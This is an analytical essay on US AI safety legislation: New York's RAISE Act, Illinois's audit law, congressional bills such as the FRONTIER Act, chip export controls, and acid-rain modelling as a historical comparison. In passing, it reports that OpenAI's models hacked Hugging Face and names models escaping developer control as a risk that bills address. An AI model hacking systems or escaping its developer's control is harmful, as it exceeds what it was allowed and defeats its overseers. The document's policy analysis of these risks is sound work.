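New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from their bill before passing it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally required a yearly audit by an outside firm with access to unredacted documents, and protected employees who reported dangers. The text that both houses passed in June 2025, which the Senate also publishes, contains neither provision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) both say that the audits were removed after the bill passed, but the two versions of the bill show that they were removed earlier.

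The passed bill still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As evidence that the law was needed, a New York State Senate document quoted a finding from OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would regulate, that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had also described the model as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

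Governor Kathy Hochul had more bargaining power than Newsom once a bill had passed. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill in exchange for signing it, and Hochul had until the end of the year to decide. In the invented example, a governor with this power could propose a 3 instead of accepting a law just under 6, and the legislature would have to agree or get nothing.

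Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After a stalemate, legislators won back some provisions. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and to explain in detail how they handle risks rather than how they "approach" them. But legislators gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a test based on companies' spending on computation, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue.

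Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first version and replaced it. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Concessions that Californian legislators had made to their opponents thus became the starting point in New York. City & State New York's account of the talks describes a dispute over whether New York should go further than California, and mentions no new evidence about risk.

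One of the legislators' gains may make risk models more useful later. Cooley notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, including extra reporting requirements, while California gave its agency no similar power. Like the Brazilian mayors, officials in the New York office could act on new analysis without a legislature's vote.

### Why Illinois kept its audits

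In Illinois, legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 and passed it two weeks later. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Much of the text follows SB 53, but the law also requires an annual audit by an independent firm with expertise in frontier model safety. Companies must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

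Illinois therefore adopted a requirement that California had dropped less than a year earlier. Several things had changed in between.

| | California, 2025 | Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed start of audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Expert support for outside checks | Working group's report | The same report was available |
| Anthropic | Backed the final bill, which had no audits | Backed the bill with audits |
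| OpenAI | Asked for another way to comply | Backed the bill with audits |
| TechNet | Demanded changes to the bill | Objected to audits |
| Similar laws in other states | None | California and New York |
| Claude Mythos | Not yet announced | Announced the month before |
| Audits in the final law | No | Yes |

Expert advice on audits cannot easily explain why Illinois kept the audit duty and California removed it, because California's legislators had that advice too. A shortage of qualified auditors doesn't explain it either. The Californian committee had chosen a 2030 start date to give the new auditing industry time to grow, and Illinois allowed two years less to prepare.

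TechNet raised a serious technical objection to the Illinois bill. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Research on auditing could answer this objection, but legislators passed the bill without waiting for an answer, as people who see lack of political will as the main obstacle to legislation would predict.

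New evidence of danger may have had some influence. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical and cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, and Mythos. The first two are incidents and Mythos is a demonstration of ability; none is a new estimate of expected harm. Legislators who had followed the news would have had more reason to worry than California's legislators did in 2025, even without better risk models.

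The split among AI companies is a better explanation for the audits in particular. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the technology industry lobbied fiercely in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. Trade groups would have found it harder to call audits unworkable when two of the companies that must undergo them had accepted the bill. Legislators also have good reason to believe a company that says it can accept a rule it would normally resist, because saying so appears to go against its own interest.

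The companies may have conceded less than it appears. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists themselves urged Illinois to help create a "de facto" national standard. For a company that already has to follow similar laws in California and New York, a matching Illinois law costs less to comply with than a different one. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reports that negotiations with Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans delayed the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that it created no civil liability. OpenAI also supported a separate Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for serious harm, according to FeedBagel's *Illinois Passes SB 315, Requiring Third-Party Safety Audits for Major AI Labs*.

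The cause could also run the other way, since OpenAI may have supported SB 315 because it expected the bill to pass and wanted a say in the details. Mythos could have influenced both the companies and the legislators, in which case the split would be partly a result of new evidence. The companies' own analysis might even have persuaded them that audits were worthwhile, but neither has published anything that would show this.

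Comparing the four bills cannot establish why Illinois kept its audits. Wiener wrote the first two, Hochul copied the second, and legislators in Illinois modelled theirs on the laws in California and New York. Each group of negotiators knew what earlier ones had accepted, so the bills are more like successive drafts than independent experiments. The table lists at least four changes that could explain the outcome in Illinois, and it omits others, such as the different governors and the rise in public concern about AI. A state that considered audits after Mythos while both companies opposed them would be a more useful comparison. Company records explaining why OpenAI's position changed would also help.

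It is also unclear how much the audits will improve safety. An auditor will check whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. Judging whether the framework is good enough would require a risk model or something close to one. Better risk models could therefore make the Illinois law more effective, although risk models seem to have played little part in getting it passed.

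### How AI becomes a party issue

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois show that Republicans can support this kind of law, though not how many would support a stricter one.

Jacobson and colleagues studied when AI bills divide the parties. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, as a follow-up to Schiff and Schiff's email experiment. Only 129 responded, about 2%, and none were from California. The results are also five years old, so they are best read as a record of opinion before most legislators had taken a side.

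| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The parties differed little on whether AI posed a problem and much more on what government should do about it. Overall, 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. But with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

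If legislators in both parties already considered the risks serious, a better estimate of those risks would not have addressed their main disagreement. Requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products was more promising, with support from 45% of legislators and again no significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI, which regulators would need to check those assessments.

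Jacobson and colleagues also examined four cases of legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican proposed regulating software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators disputed whether bias was a real problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule giving the public access to information about how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously, with help from the bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts released more people.

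Colorado's two cases suggest that experts can reduce party conflict, though divisions within industry could explain the difference between the cases equally well. In 2021 no academics testified on a bill about insurers' use of AI, ten insurance associations opposed it or sought major changes, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for the limits. But opposition was also much weaker, with only two hostile witnesses, and the organisations that used the technology disagreed among themselves.

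Jacobson and colleagues excluded bills that failed, so they cannot tell how often party conflict stopped a bill. They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a disclosure rule as a first step towards stricter regulation, while Republicans accept it because it costs businesses little or makes stricter regulation less likely. This agreement had already weakened in Illinois. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, Democrats and at least one Republican wanted some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity too, but a small group of Republicans voted against the change.

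The laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026 rely mostly on disclosure, so they do not show whether the agreement extends to stronger rules. None of the three bans the release of dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have. That ban would have been a harder test of the agreement.

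## Committees and floor time: AI bills in the US Congress

Congress could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single clause in a federal bill, and some Republicans have been trying to pass one since 2025. That year Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as Lennett describes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Supporters put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

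### Why the moratorium failed

The moratorium would have displaced all state laws written specifically for AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz but then withdrew her support because she thought it would stop states from protecting children and musicians. After their deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, so not all of the 99 senators who voted for removal opposed the idea. Individual Republicans also had unusual bargaining power because the budget bill passed the Senate only when the vice-president broke a tie, and party leaders could not risk losing votes over AI.

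Estimates of mass harm played little visible part. Blackburn worried about harms that states were already dealing with, and in March 2026 she proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. A better estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would not have addressed her objection, though it might have given other senators another reason to vote no.

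In late 2025, Republicans tried again to block state AI laws by adding a measure to the annual defence bill. People in Washington call this bill "must-pass" because Congress has passed one every year for half a century, and a measure attached to it needs no floor time of its own. But party leaders will drop an addition that puts the whole bill at risk, and they dropped this one. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the block controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

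### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise called the Great American AI Act. LawAI says the 269-page draft is unpopular with both parties.

The draft covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these developers would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks of each new model before releasing it, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The definition of catastrophic risk used the same casualty and damage figures as California's and New York's laws, so the drafters probably copied those figures instead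 of making a new estimate.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises the bill's audits most. Auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which Illinois does not require. The draft did not force companies to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill she introduced would.

In return, for three years, states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. It lists consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, among critics of the preemption clause. Safety groups disagreed about whether to accept the deal.

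The value of the trade depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose state laws prevent 5% of the expected harm each year, the draft would prevent 15%, and a stronger federal law would prevent 25% but take another year to pass. Over three years, accepting the draft gives 15 + 15 + 15 = 45. Refusing it gives 5 + 25 + 25 = 55 if the stronger law passes, and 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 if it doesn't. Refusing is better only if the stronger law has more than a 75% chance of passing. If state laws prevented 10% of the harm instead, the break-even chance would fall to 50%. A risk model could help estimate how much harm each option would prevent, but estimating the stronger law's chance of passing requires a political forecast.

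The newsletter Transformer doubted that this argument would decide the outcome. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and some senior Republicans thought the draft left states too much power. Transformer therefore expected the bill, which it considered the most serious on AI safety so far, to fail for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

### Eleven bills for several committees

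The House sends a bill to every committee that has jurisdiction over any of the bill's subjects. The Great American AI Act dealt with research funding, cybersecurity, schools, workforce training and AI safety, so it would have gone to as many as eight committees if Obernolte and Trahan had not split it up.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says at one point that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, and at another that the sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills for different committees and the Science Committee approved only its own share. The second account is more plausible, because the draft covered several subjects outside that committee's jurisdiction. The July date isn't quite right either, since Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the committee approved Obernolte's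 bill to put the government's AI testing centre into law. So several of the bills, but probably not all 11, got through committee in June and July. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said he hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

A hypothetical example shows why sponsors might split a bill and later recombine it. If each of eight committees independently had a 70% chance of approving its part in time, all eight would do so only about 6% of the time (0.7^8). Sponsors of eight separate bills could expect five or six to get through. A single bill's real chances are better because the Speaker can set deadlines for committees. But splitting a bill means its popular parts can no longer help the unpopular ones pass. In this case, the Science Committee's bills advanced while the safety rules remained in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

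Jurisdiction can also influence which agency a bill puts in charge. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills announced by the House Homeland Security Committee, all built around the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. One bill would create a board that could investigate major cyberattacks but not enforce its findings. The committee's members had seen the danger for themselves in May, when Anthropic gave them a live demonstration of Mythos, but they still chose agencies they already oversaw.

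Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, test new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, their November bill gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline. The NSA's staffing could therefore matter as much as the quality of its tests.

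### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he, Trahan and four other representatives had introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the June draft, according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases. They narrowed the preemption clause, tightened the audit rules and directed companies to report serious incidents to a new senior official in the Commerce Department. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

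This is fairly good evidence that outside critics can change a bill's text before committees take it up. It is harder to say how much their reasoning mattered, because the sponsors also had to offer something to win allies.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models and asked for a markup in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping only for a hearing in November. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Liccardo complained that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor.

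On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that it would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

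The midterms best explain the change on state laws. In July Trahan needed a Republican House to pass her bill, and many Republicans wanted preemption in return. After November she could wait for a Democratic House in January. The rules on self-improvement are more likely to reflect new information, since AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes growing concern that AI systems now do more of the development work themselves.

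Three other representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. This bill would also let states set stricter rules. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so the dispute over preemption isn't purely partisan. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text, and a risk modeller could most easily influence it at that stage.

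President Trump could also veto either bill. In September he and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits. AP reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### Who should handle AI in Congress

Supporters of AI laws have proposed several ways around the division of work among committees. The simplest is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties launched in November. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus cannot mark up a bill or send it to the floor, but its briefings might still matter, since the staffer whose briefings increased cosponsorship in Zelizer's experiment also worked for a bipartisan caucus.

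Senators have argued more about a new committee. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in a letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader (Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the committee to have enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up with AI, while existing committees continued their work. He also asked the next leader to support outside evaluation of AI and to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

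One candidate in the leadership election, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, favoured a joint committee of both chambers. It would develop proposals that crossed committee boundaries while existing committees continued to work on urgent bills. Senators whose committees would lose some control were less enthusiastic. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from it and other committees "makes no sense". Van Hollen lost the election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer had not taken a position on a new committee.

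In 2023 Schumer tried to bring expertise to the whole Senate through nine private forums, where technology executives, researchers and others talked to senators about AI. The forums led to a plan that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). But bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and privacy all failed despite the forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations. Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Congress has also held public hearings on frontier models without passing a law on them.

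Van Hollen also backed a proposal from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, that would give some bipartisan bills a faster floor vote once they had passed committee, but require a two-thirds majority to pass them. That is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, seven more than it takes to end debate. Sponsors might accept the higher threshold because a popular bill can die waiting for a floor vote.

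### How chip controls got into the defence bill

Congress has moved much faster on exports of AI chips. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed giving US buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Party leaders removed his measure from that year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it. By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three similar measures in this year's defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

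| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to them |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips, after talks with allies |

A scandal at Nvidia helped the push for export controls in Congress. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump pressed the board to bring him back, and it did so 11 days later. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had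 never believed the woman was a spy.

But the measures predated the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and lawmakers were already trying to add all three measures to the defence bill in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The scandal broke when the bills were ready and negotiators were finishing the defence package, which closely matches Kingdon's description of a policy window. Republicans also had an incentive to set the terms before Democrats took over Congress the following January.

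The defence bill would also be hard for Trump to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants more military spending and money for the Iran war, so he would have to sign almost anything in the bill (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of chip measures up to a 65% chance before the last committee chair approved them.

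Better analysis does not obviously explain the change since 2025. Opponents had argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would give its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. The scandal did not refute that argument. One technical objection did weaken. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its own software, which can report where a chip is.

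People who want laws on frontier models could try to use next year's defence bill in the same way. But chip controls had support from Republicans worried about China, and the 2025 preemption clause shows that leaders will remove a measure when enough people object.

### Which disputes a risk model could settle

Better estimates of risk could resolve some of the disagreements over these bills, but several of the most important ones are about power.

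| Point in dispute | What a better risk model could do |
|---|---|
| Whether rules should cover models that a company uses only internally | Estimate how much harm could happen before release |
| How often auditors should inspect a company | Show how much the danger could grow between audits |
| Which agency should test models | Show which dangers are largest, though not which committee should give up control |
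| Whether to give up state laws in return for federal audits | Estimate how much harm each would prevent, but not the chance of a better deal later |
| Whether states should be allowed to regulate AI development at all | Little, because this is about how to divide power between states and the federal government |
| Whether Congress needs an AI committee | Little, because the main objection is that existing committees would lose control |
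| Whether to help the other party pass a bill before an election | Nothing |

The question in the fifth row is only partly factual. The White House says that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A risk model might confirm that a virus or cyberattack would cross state lines, but someone could accept that and still want California to act while Congress does nothing.

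The first two rows may matter more in 2027, when party leaders have less reason to avoid a vote. Cruz told AP that he hopes both parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. He, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have drafted a bill on such risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Risk models would matter most under a bill that Anthropic began showing to lawmakers in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock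 of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

California's law uses the same figures mainly to decide which risks a company must assess and report. Anthropic's draft would use them to help decide whether the government can stop a product worth billions of dollars. A judge would have to decide how likely such a disaster was and how soon it could happen, and the company's lawyers would dispute the estimates. If the best risk model had a 200-fold range, as SaferAI's did for ransomware, the company could argue for the bottom of the range and the government for the top.

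## When a model shaped a decision: acid rain, ozone and leaded petrol

No published risk model appears to have determined what an AI law requires, so the best evidence of how such a model can affect legislation comes from older problems. Acid rain is the most useful comparison because governments in the United States and Europe both paid for large studies of it in the 1980s. The American study had little direct effect on the law that followed, while the European study produced a computer model whose results became the basis of a treaty.

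Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, mostly from burning coal, and nitrogen oxides turn into acid in the air. The wind can carry the pollution hundreds of kilometres before it falls on lakes and soils, and fish die where the ground cannot neutralise the acid. The people who would pay for cleaner power stations therefore often live far from those whose lakes would recover. In the US the pollution travelled mainly from the Midwest to the Northeast, and in Europe much of it went from Britain and central Europe to Scandinavia.

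### NAPAP and the 1990 law

In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and gave it ten years to find out what caused acid rain, how much damage it did and what the government should do about it. The programme cost about $500 million. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reports that the results suited neither side. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, as environmental groups said. But only 4% of the lakes that researchers sampled were acidic, and they found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops.

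In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to roughly halve power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions. Companies received tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, so a company that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. NAPAP had not yet finished its integrated assessment, which was meant to compare the costs and effects of different policies. Russell, who chaired the board that reviewed NAPAP, judges in *NAPAP* that the programme had virtually no influence on the law. Russell blames late and poorly explained results, but also politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues.

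*Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how NAPAP lost touch with legislators. The programme had planned assessments for 1985, 1987 and 1989. Then a new director moved money from comparing policies to natural science, and the programme disbanded the group responsible for the assessments. The first appeared two years late, and critics praised its science but objected to what its summary left out. The second and third never appeared. By its own count, NAPAP spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment, so in 1990 legislators had many findings about lakes, soils and trees but few comparisons of policies. Even the finished assessment had important gaps on costs and benefits, according to *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*.

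The law might have been weaker if the assessment had been published on time. A former head of one of the agencies involved later said that the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish a report that did not support all of its proposals. While the bills were still before Congress, Kulp, who had directed NAPAP's research, wrote in *Acid Rain* that the damage was between negligible and modest, and expected no significant increase over the next 50 years at current pollution levels. He recommended slower and cheaper controls. People who expect better risk models to lead to more AI laws usually assume that the models will show a large risk.

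The assessment might also have been wrong. Kulp noted that nobody had quantified the effects on human health. *Acid rain in Europe and the United States* (Menz and Seip, 2004) explains that damage to forests and soils proved less serious than people had feared, but health became the main reason to control sulphur dioxide, because it forms fine particles that people breathe in. Power stations cut emissions by far more than the law's goals, at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. A comparison of costs and benefits in 1989 would therefore probably have understated the benefits and overstated the costs.

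Russell's verdict is somewhat harsh. Pielke and Betsill say that it is misleading to call NAPAP irrelevant, and that it influenced the law indirectly and unsystematically. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* goes further and treats the 1990 amendments as the programme's legacy. Industry had disputed that industrial emissions caused most of the acidification, and NAPAP had strengthened the evidence that they did. Kulp's article shows that many of its results were public before the vote. Peterson and Shriner (2004) point out in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* that NAPAP's survey of lakes in the 1980s also gave later researchers a baseline for judging whether the law had worked.

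Still, it is hard to find a vote that NAPAP changed, and politics explains the timing better. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to be an environmental president, and his proposal for tradable allowances ended a decade of deadlock between regions.

### How RAINS worked

The European model was called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). Researchers began building it in the early 1980s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, which had members on both sides of the Cold War. It linked five calculations.

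1. It estimated each region's sulphur emissions from the fuel people burned there, the sulphur in that fuel and any equipment that removed it. Forecasts of future fuel use came from governments' own energy plans.
2. It listed the ways to cut emissions, such as low-sulphur fuel or equipment that cleans chimney gases, and ranked them by cost per tonne in each country.
3. It used a Norwegian weather model to estimate how much of each region's sulphur would land in each square of a grid covering Europe, averaged over several years of weather.
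4. It compared the sulphur landing in each square with the critical load, which is the most that an ecosystem can receive over the long term without harm. A lake on bare granite has a low critical load, while limestone soil can neutralise much more acid.
5. It searched for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a chosen target for deposition, the amount of sulphur that lands, in every square.

A hypothetical example shows why a source's location matters. Of each tonne of sulphur that source A emits, 0.6 tonnes reach a lake, and cutting its emissions costs 100 a tonne. Of each tonne that source B emits, 0.2 tonnes reach the lake, and cutting its emissions costs 50 a tonne. The government wants to cut the sulphur reaching the lake by 6 tonnes.

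| Plan | Tonnes cut at A | Tonnes cut at B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A alone | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cut both equally | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1,125 |
| Cut B alone | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |

Cutting emissions at A is the cheaper way to protect the lake, even though each tonne costs half as much to cut at B. Keeping a tonne out of the lake costs 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167, at A and 50 ÷ 0.2, or 250, at B. In reality each further tonne usually costs more to cut than the last, so the cheapest plan for Europe combined cuts of different sizes in many countries.

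The best plan can remain the best despite a fair amount of error in the model. *The RAINS model* (Amann, Cofala and colleagues, 2004) describes a test that put the uncertainty in the transport estimates at 10% to 30%. If A really sent only 0.45 of each tonne to the lake, a quarter less than the model assumed, keeping a tonne out of the lake would cost 222 at A, still less than at B. A would still be the right place to cut, but a 10-tonne cut there would spare the lake only 4.5 tonnes instead of the 6 the model predicted.

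In *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe*, Amann, Bertok and colleagues (1992) gave negotiators 11 plans for the year 2000, including the five below. The critical load here is the level that would protect 95% of the ecosystems in a square. The plans aimed for multiples of the critical load because available technology could not have met it everywhere.

| Plan | Cost per year (billion German marks) | Ecosystems receiving more than their critical load |
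|---|---|---|
| Governments' existing plans | 15.4 | 22% |
| Cheapest cuts that reach 2.5 times the critical load | 24.4 | 15% |
| Cheapest cuts that reach 1.5 times the critical load | 45.5 | 5% |
| Spending rules that ignore where the sulphur lands | 51.8 | 5% |
| Every available control | 84.4 | 4% |

The third plan would have cost 46% less than using every available control, while leaving only one more ecosystem in a hundred unprotected. It would also have spread the costs very unevenly. Poland would have spent 1.81% of its GDP and France 0.17%, while Greece could have more than doubled its 1980 emissions, because deposition there would have stayed below the critical load almost everywhere. Governments could use the model to find the cheapest plan for Europe, but they still had to decide how to divide the cost among countries.

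### Why European negotiators used the model

European governments had decided to act before they had the RAINS model. In 1979 they signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, and in 1985 many of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they reached the 1985 agreement without an integrated model. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the convention's members decided in 1988 to base the next agreements on critical loads, after industry and negotiators had asked for a sounder basis for cuts. Negotiators therefore needed a way to work out how much each country should cut, and RAINS could calculate this.

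Amann and Cofala's team recall that negotiators took little interest in RAINS while it could only show the effects of emission cuts that somebody else had chosen. They became more interested once it could find the cheapest way to meet a target. People building AI risk models could learn from this, because most of their models still estimate the harm from a given system and do not search for the cheapest way to reduce it.

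Governments also supplied much of the model's data, including their own maps of critical loads and forecasts of their energy use, so a delegate who disliked a result could not easily blame a foreign institute's data. During the talks, negotiators asked for a set of calculations, studied the results and asked for another. They compared RAINS with two other models, from London and Stockholm. IIASA's international membership made the results more credible in both Eastern and Western Europe.

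The final plan was to close 60% of the gap between the 1990 deposition and the critical load. For example, a square that received 30 units of sulphur and could bear 10 had a gap of 20, so the target was to cut deposition by 12. Most countries accepted the resulting cuts as their obligations in the 1994 sulphur protocol.

Negotiators worried a good deal about the model's uncertainties at first. Amann and colleagues report that the negotiators later argued more about the political assumptions, such as how ambitious the target should be. They may have realised these assumptions were more uncertain than the model. Some delegates may also have raised doubts about the science just to delay a vote until they had more support at home.

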